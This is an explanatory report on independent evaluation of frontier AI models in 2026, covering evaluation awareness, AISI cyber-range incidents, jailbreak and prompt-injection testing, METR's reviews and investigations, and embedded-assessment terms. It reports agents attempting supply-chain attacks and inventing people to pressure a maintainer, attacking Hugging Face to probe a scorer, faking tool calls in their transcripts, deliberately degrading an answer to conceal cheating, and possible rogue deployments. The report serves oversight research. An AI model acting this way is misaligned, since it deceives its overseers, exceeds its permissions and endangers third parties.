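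Work on OLMo 3, an open model, suggests that the pattern is not limited to OpenAI. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracks the model's stated awareness of being evaluated across successive stages of training. This awareness fell sharply when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then rose again on every benchmark during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. A follow-up to the o3 work, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, found that reinforcement learning made a model favour hints about what would earn a reward over direct instructions. If that holds more widely, good behaviour in a test may partly reflect the model's guess about what the grader will reward.

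### 122 runs with live internet access

AISI's best-known finding about behaviour in 2026 came from a July comparison of two cyber ranges, its simulated networks for hacking tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, with live internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

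AISI's review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions harmed anyone.

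The counts imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. These results show that the behaviour is possible, but the rates of 21%, 3% and zero are a poor guide to how often it would recur, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

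The set-up also encouraged the misbehaviour. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. These faults don't explain every case, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

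The people and systems involved were real, which no simulation can match, but AISI could not establish when the agent understood that they were real. An agent may wrongly decide that a real website is part of an exercise, so real surroundings do not solve the problem of evaluation awareness.

AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These make testing safer, but an agent without open internet access has fewer chances to show this sort of behaviour.

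### The same temptation in a simulation

AISI then built a propensity test based on what had gone wrong. The model gets a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and someone appears to have left internet access on by accident. Nothing is connected to the real internet, and other language models generate the response to each command. The test checks whether the model attempts a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on.

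AISI tested Astra before its release, again without the cyber classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before AISI's result, gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the set-or counting rule may have changed, and the two figures are not evidence of an increase.

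When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count in the system card fell thirtyfold, to 2 runs in 500. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%. The remaining cases are still troubling because the new instructions left much less room for misunderstanding.

Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes went ahead, including when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The attack rate alone doesn't reflect this difference, which matters because a human supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped many of Astra's attacks.

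In one of OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Sol behaved worse than Astra. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted a vulnerable system nearby that they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in none. OpenAI designed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It says it did not train Astra on similar planted targets, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

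Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated that incident, did not find the drop to zero encouraging. Transformer quotes him as saying that it looked like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI fixing particular behaviours but leaving the underlying drives in place. AISI's result gives his view some support, because Astra still misbehaved often when it faced a related temptation in a different setting. But Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it was sure that nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network.

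### From test rates to ordinary use

Evaluators choose situations that make misconduct likely and often remove safeguards that customers cannot remove, so these percentages don't measure how likely a model is to misbehave for an ordinary user. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

To estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, evaluators would need to multiply how often each kind of situation arises by how often the model misbehaves in it, then add up the results. If one job in 10,000 resembled AISI's simulation, a 29.2% attack rate would contribute about three attacks per 100,000 jobs. Nobody knows what share of jobs actually resemble the simulation, and for most users it is probably far smaller.

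OpenAI's simulation of past coding work avoids some of this difficulty because it starts from tasks that people actually set. An automated monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times in 54,218 tasks, or about once in every 1,600. That rate is low for a single user but would add up to more than 600 flags in a million similar tasks. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The count depends on what the monitor detects. The tasks also came from OpenAI's staff, whose work and permissions differ from the public's, and OpenAI considers the result more useful for judging risk inside the company.

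The damage from each case of misconduct depends on what the model can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. A developer that halves its model's rate of misconduct but also makes the model much better at hacking may not have reduced the risk.

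### Measuring safeguards in hours

AISI's experts test safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they need to find one distinguishes systems where a pass-or-fail result would not, because they have found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. That time also gives a rough idea of how much effort a skilled attacker would need.

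The search time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of about 40 times. This finding comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research on more than 30 systems, as summarised in December 2025 in the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Protection still varied from company to company.

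Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. The time needed to find a jailbreak depends on who is searching, what they already know about the system, and how much access they have. A team that has broken one version will probably start on the next with better ideas, which makes the improvement in safeguards look smaller than it is. The hours also cover only the first discovery. If the person who finds a jailbreak shares it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the problem.

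Other tests count successful attacks. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its red-teaming contests. These attacks use malicious text to try to redirect an agent that reads it. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. These figures come from OpenAI's system card. Reusing the same attacks makes models easier to compare than timing a team of experts does, but it shows less about what a person would achieve by inventing new ones.

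An attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. On OpenAI's internal tests of the same kind of attack, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker has a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 50% chance in about 330. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

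A test result also applies only to the layer that was attacked. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the filters that surround it in a product, so the results understate how well customers' versions are protected. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in one set of tests from an automated attacker that it had kept out of training. Outside testers provide a stronger check of this, because the developer cannot train against methods it has never seen.

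## How evaluators review a developer's evidence and investigate incidents

When evaluators review a risk report, they start from the developer's results and the argument built on them, instead of producing their own results as they do when testing a model. They ask for evidence the developer hasn't published, interview staff where they can, and judge whether the evidence supports each claim in the argument. However, the developer has chosen most of that evidence, and the reviewers often can't check it.

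### Reviewing an argument claim by claim

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By sabotage it meant harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself outside the company, and argued that each added little risk. It also made three general claims about Opus 4 that, if true, would lower the risk in all nine.

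METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives separate verdicts on the reasoning behind each claim, the information Anthropic supplied, and the claim itself. METR reserved the word "critical" for problems serious enough to make it disagree with the report's main conclusion, and found none. On the three general claims, its verdicts were:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | Reasoning | Information | METR's view of the claim |
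|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agrees |
| On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agrees |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same across conversations | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Mostly agrees |

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with bad motives would have to work out how to conceal them without writing anything down, which seemed beyond Opus 4. METR replied that keeping such thoughts out of the chain of thought might need no planning, because training could have made it a habit. The model might also recognise tests silently, which would weaken the evidence from Anthropic's alignment tests. METR still thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and METR's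 experience with earlier models, and it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

Unpublished evidence mattered in this dispute. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assurances like those it later got from OpenAI, including one that training had never directly penalised the model for writing down deceptive thoughts. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

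METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare those answers with what the employees believed. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time of publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one person can't confirm much of a checklist that ranges from training methods to sandbagging. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into newer models.

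METR could make some of its objections without secret data. For instance, when Anthropic trained Opus 4 not to cheat for rewards, it saw mentions of cheating in the chain of thought fall at the same rate as cheating in the code. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had not just learned to hide its cheating, since mentions would then have fallen faster. METR didn't think anyone knew what rates to expect from a model that had learned to hide its cheating. Anthropic had also used how easily people could jailbreak Opus 4 as evidence about how well the model handled complex tasks, but METR saw almost no connection between the two.

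Anthropic's report improved during the review, which took about ten weeks. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The total fell by 11, but some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the earlier ones. The published documents show little of this improvement.

### When the conclusion is right but the evidence is poor

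METR was much harsher about the evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 argument that automated research and development posed very little risk of catastrophe. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey showed very little because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR had found in its own research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

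METR agreed with the conclusion anyway. By the time of its review, it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and no one had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but the weaknesses in the survey and the reasoning are the more useful finding. They would remain if Anthropic made the same kind of argument about its next model. The new evidence was about Opus 4.6 and would not carry over to a stronger model.

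The February report also relied heavily on evidence it did not include, such as results from internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic had marked each redaction and asked METR to comment on them. METR considered the redactions reasonable and identified the few that mattered to its assessment. Those concerned the computing behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1.

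### Could agents go rogue inside four companies?

METR made its own argument about risk in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026. Between 16 February and 16 March, it examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment could withstand the companies' security and monitoring.

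Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR added its own tests, published sources, and the results of an exercise in which one of its staff had tried to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try), and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them).

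METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the risk to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

"Plausibly" is a fairly low standard, and the evidence on motive is the hardest to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a model that obtained the answer key for its task and then made its answer worse on purpose, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal the cheating. That shows a model trying to deceive the person in charge of it. Organising copies of itself to run in secret would go much further, and METR had to judge how much the deception suggests about whether a model would do that.

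The way METR recruited the companies also limits what readers can infer. Until a company approved the use of its unpublished information, it could leave without METR disclosing that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company dropped out, perhaps because its results were alarming. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is little help in judging which of the four had the biggest problem.

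### The attack on Hugging Face

After an incident, evaluators ask what the agents did and why. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

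In ExploitGym, an agent has to use a specified software flaw to obtain a hidden string, called the flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

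OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of this message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The three investigators could not read all of it in six days, so they used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The software they used to classify transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the ExploitGym runs.

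### Why the agents did it

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right one for any of their tasks, so they did not need to steal the answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, hoping to see records of other ExploitGym runs. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

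The evidence for this motive is good. The agents discussed the scorer at length in their messages and chains of thought, and the attack grew out of earlier projects to fool it. But Wijk and colleagues could not test the explanation by experiment, for example by running the same agents again, telling them that nobody checks the transcripts, and seeing whether they still attack. That would require the main model involved, which was unreleased and highly persistent. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

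It is also puzzling that so many agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They reasoned that the board's research would be useful to all of them, and they seemed generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and most never used the board. The 90% figure applies only to agents that had already spent hours in a group devoted largely to cheating.

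The agents had also tampered with some of the records the investigators were reading. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had faked a tool call, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small tests like this one, but their classifier missed several known cases, and a careful forgery would have been harder to spot. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, so the evidence about their motives is more trustworthy than the record of their actions.

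Estimates also depended on how the investigators instructed the classifier. Using it, they estimated that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but those used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer.

### What six days left out

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a project stage. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for one that had coordinated hundreds of others. The later visits also gave them a much more complete set of transcripts. If they had stopped after two days, they would have misunderstood how the agents organised themselves.

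Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether ExploitGym contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. Answers to these excluded questions would help most in predicting whether the behaviour will recur. The investigators also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, so they relied on the company for some facts. For example, OpenAI told them it had seen no agent succeed in creating a Hugging Face account.

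Readers of the public report see less of the evidence than the investigators did. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages and that of the outside investigation as 91. Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

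A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, has after a crash. METR has asked for something similar. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes examining a developer's internal incidents as part of a wider assessment, and checking whether training may be suppressing the signs of worse misalignment.

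METR is also looking into incidents involving Anthropic's agents, but no findings seem to be public yet. METR's list of posts included no such report as of 23 November 2026, though the list also omits some reports METR did publish, including the one on Hugging Face. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the METR staff who now work inside Anthropic may publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

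### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

In its review of the February report, METR criticized Anthropic for ignoring the possibility that AI could speed up research before automating it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure this speedup at Anthropic, in a project separate from the embedded assessment that began in October. It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. METR published the results on 5 November.

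According to METR's summary, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, the data includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing used for training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, the amount of code that staff and agents produced, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

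The clearest public result comes from an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, which outsiders can't use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

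METR's overall estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR judged this wider range from all the evidence, while the interval for the index was calculated statistically. Both apply only to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether a model has succeeded.

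### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's progress is now 2 times as fast as before, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. If progress is actually 1.3 times as fast, AI adds only 0.24, and if it is 3 times as fast, AI adds 1.6. AI's contribution could therefore vary more than sixfold even if the 80% were exactly right.

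The timing fits this explanation. Rodriguez points out in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that the acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. A burst of hiring or a research breakthrough could have started it but would not explain why it has lasted. Anthropic's researchers also described large gains, mostly from using AI as an assistant, with early signs of more independent contributions.

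In informal polls on Slack, staff using the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, in line with its criticism of the survey in the February report. Even if the answers were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. A project that spends 55% of its time on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the rest waiting for training runs, would finish only about twice as fast.

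Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's challenge to the benchmark result the strongest. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This is below METR's confidence interval for the index but within its overall range. The interval presumably covers the scatter of the scores around a trend, whereas Ord questions which trend to fit.

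METR tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out some models, and almost every version gave a figure of about two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced by it. Still, Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when one compares its models with those of other companies, so some of it may have been Anthropic catching up. METR also acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

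METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### What Anthropic took out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, particularly for a report about the danger of AI progressing too fast.

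But it leaves readers unable to settle disputes like the one with Ord. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, responded that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. He may be right, but without the missing evidence, outsiders can't judge whether 1.4 or 2 is the better estimate. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

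Two points give some reason to trust that judgement. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was probably not just confirming what it already believed. McCandlish, who is not a neutral witness, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Neither point does much to support the 80% figure, which relies more on the redacted evidence than the benchmark result does.

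METR could also use the assessment to check Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, but the uncertainty in that figure is far larger than the 0.03 separating it from two. In its review of the August report, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It was still evaluating what that meant for its commitments.

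## The terms on which evaluators get access and publish

Before starting work, evaluators sign an agreement that largely determines what they can find out. It sets which models, documents and people they can access, and what the developer can cut from the published report. Anthropic, for example, cut most of the strongest evidence from METR's report on its eleven-week study.

### What each level of access reveals

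At the lowest level of access, evaluators use the same public interface as customers. They need no agreement with the developer, and METR had none for its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models. These tests can show that a released model can do something dangerous or tends to misbehave. They are much weaker evidence that a model can't do something, because a safeguard may have blocked the attempt. Any warning also comes after the public has the model.

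Developers can share a checkpoint earlier, as OpenAI has done since GPT-4. A bad result can then still delay the release or lead to better safeguards.

Evaluators can learn more from checkpoints taken at several stages of training than from the final one alone. Halfway through training, a model may start reasoning about how to deceive its overseers, then later stop writing such thoughts down, so that the final version looks harmless. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that intermediate checkpoints take little effort to share, because a developer can offer them through an API while training continues.

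When a version without safeguards fails a task, the failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability, since this version doesn't refuse. But evaluators can't learn from testing it how well the safeguards protect the public version.

Internal documents let evaluators check the developer's reasoning. METR (2026), for instance, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its study of rogue deployments, METR used unpublished information to assess whole companies, so it did not have to wait for a model release.

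But an accurate document can still leave out what matters. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, which would have reassured a reviewer who saw only that figure. According to Charnock and colleagues, though, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the hacking tests during which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Evaluators with employee-like access can look for such gaps in the live systems and question the people who run them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

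### Two pledges and a letter

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, whatever its competitors did. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman pledged on the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

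Six days later, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum also maintains AEF-1, a standard for the access, independence and transparency of third-party evaluations. Some signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, work at universities. Others work at METR, Transluce, SecureBio and FAR.AI, so they have seen what goes wrong in such arrangements but also have an interest in the outcome.

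### Seven choices in an embedded assessment

Five of the eight people who wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It came out in September, before either company had announced its terms. People from METR and Apollo Research gave feedback. The paper firmly favours embedding, and it also sets out the drawbacks of each choice in unusual detail.

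Charnock and colleagues want assessors to examine, at minimum, how the developer monitors its internal agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models stay aligned during training and use. Assessors would check which activity the monitors cover, how reliably they detect misbehaviour, and whether someone reviews the alerts in time to prevent harm. Testing the limits on agents requires close inspection of sandboxes and access controls, which a developer may not want any outsider to see. Judging whether alignment methods will work on stronger models requires expertise comparable to that of the developer's senior researchers.

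Assessors can test systems, question staff and read documents, and Charnock and colleagues recommend all three so that the findings from each can be checked against the others. They think assessors should have the same access as employees doing similar work, and that a developer should give a specific reason for refusing any request. But testing a live monitor may set off false alarms or disrupt real work, and employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that assessors can't see.

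Assessors could stay at the company for a fixed period, which is easy to plan for but may end before they finish. They could instead stay until they have answered their questions, though the two sides may disagree about when that is. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because developers change their internal systems so often that findings soon go out of date. A continuous presence would take staff away from other evaluations, and long contact might make assessors too friendly with the people they assess. To counter that, colleagues who work outside the company could review the findings.

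The timing of visits matters only if assessors are not present continuously. A developer that arranges each visit separately can choose moments when it expects good results. Regular visits prevent that but give the developer time to prepare. Visits after an incident depend on the developer reporting it, and surprise visits are hard to organise when assessors need vetting, laptops and supervision. Charnock and colleagues recommend regular reviews as a stopgap, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

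An evaluation contract should settle access, the handling of information, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Legal protection can include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. To protect independence, evaluators could rotate their staff, or bar them for a time from joining the company they assessed. But new assessors would have to learn the systems from scratch after each rotation, and job restrictions make recruitment harder.

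Charnock and colleagues want a detailed public report at least every three months. The evaluator would control the text and state whether any redactions affect the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss a clause that would let the developer stop publication, which might persuade more companies to take part. Because the clause would also let companies bury bad results, they want guarantees against that.

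**Where to take serious concerns.** A named senior employee should be responsible for the developer's response, and the board or another oversight body should be told about unresolved problems. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for cases where the board fails to act. They acknowledge that this prospect might deter companies while embedding is voluntary.

The case for a continuous presence relies heavily on comparisons with other industries. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and examiners in the largest banks. These inspectors and examiners have legal authority, whereas evaluators are at an AI company because it agreed to have them. Early exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI provide more direct evidence. They uncovered real problems but were short and involved very few people.

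### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November. A dash in the table marks a term that does not appear in the accounts by CNA, ITPro or thezvi (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Arrangement | People and duration | Scope | Contact with staff | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | — | Narrow investigations, such as one chapter of the August risk report | — | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval |
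| Anthropic, middle tier | — | More information than the lowest tier | — | No approval needed | Evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and company practices | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, with some exceptions | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can challenge redactions publicly |
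| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | — | Misalignment in one large training run; a test of monitoring still under negotiation | — | After OpenAI's redactions | Confidential information |
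| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers who can provide context | Nothing about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | — | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds | Confidential information |

METR has by far the broadest remit at Anthropic. It can follow a problem from a model to the company's handling of it, and Anthropic encourages its employees to help. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The terms are much more restrictive in the lowest tier, where SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, even though Anthropic considers freedom to publish one of four requirements for evaluating frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede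 a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the current review.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, doubts that METR's team is large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of them, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He is probably right that six people will miss a lot, but METR is free to choose what to look at, so it can concentrate on whatever seems most worrying.

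Apollo has the same number of people at OpenAI but a much narrower task. It will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and examine training runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This improves on testing a finished model shortly before its release. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property.

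METR's work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower.

Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. The two also intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

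Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well help OpenAI train safer models, but a team that helps debug a training run is badly placed to judge that run independently.

### OpenAI's attestation rule

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

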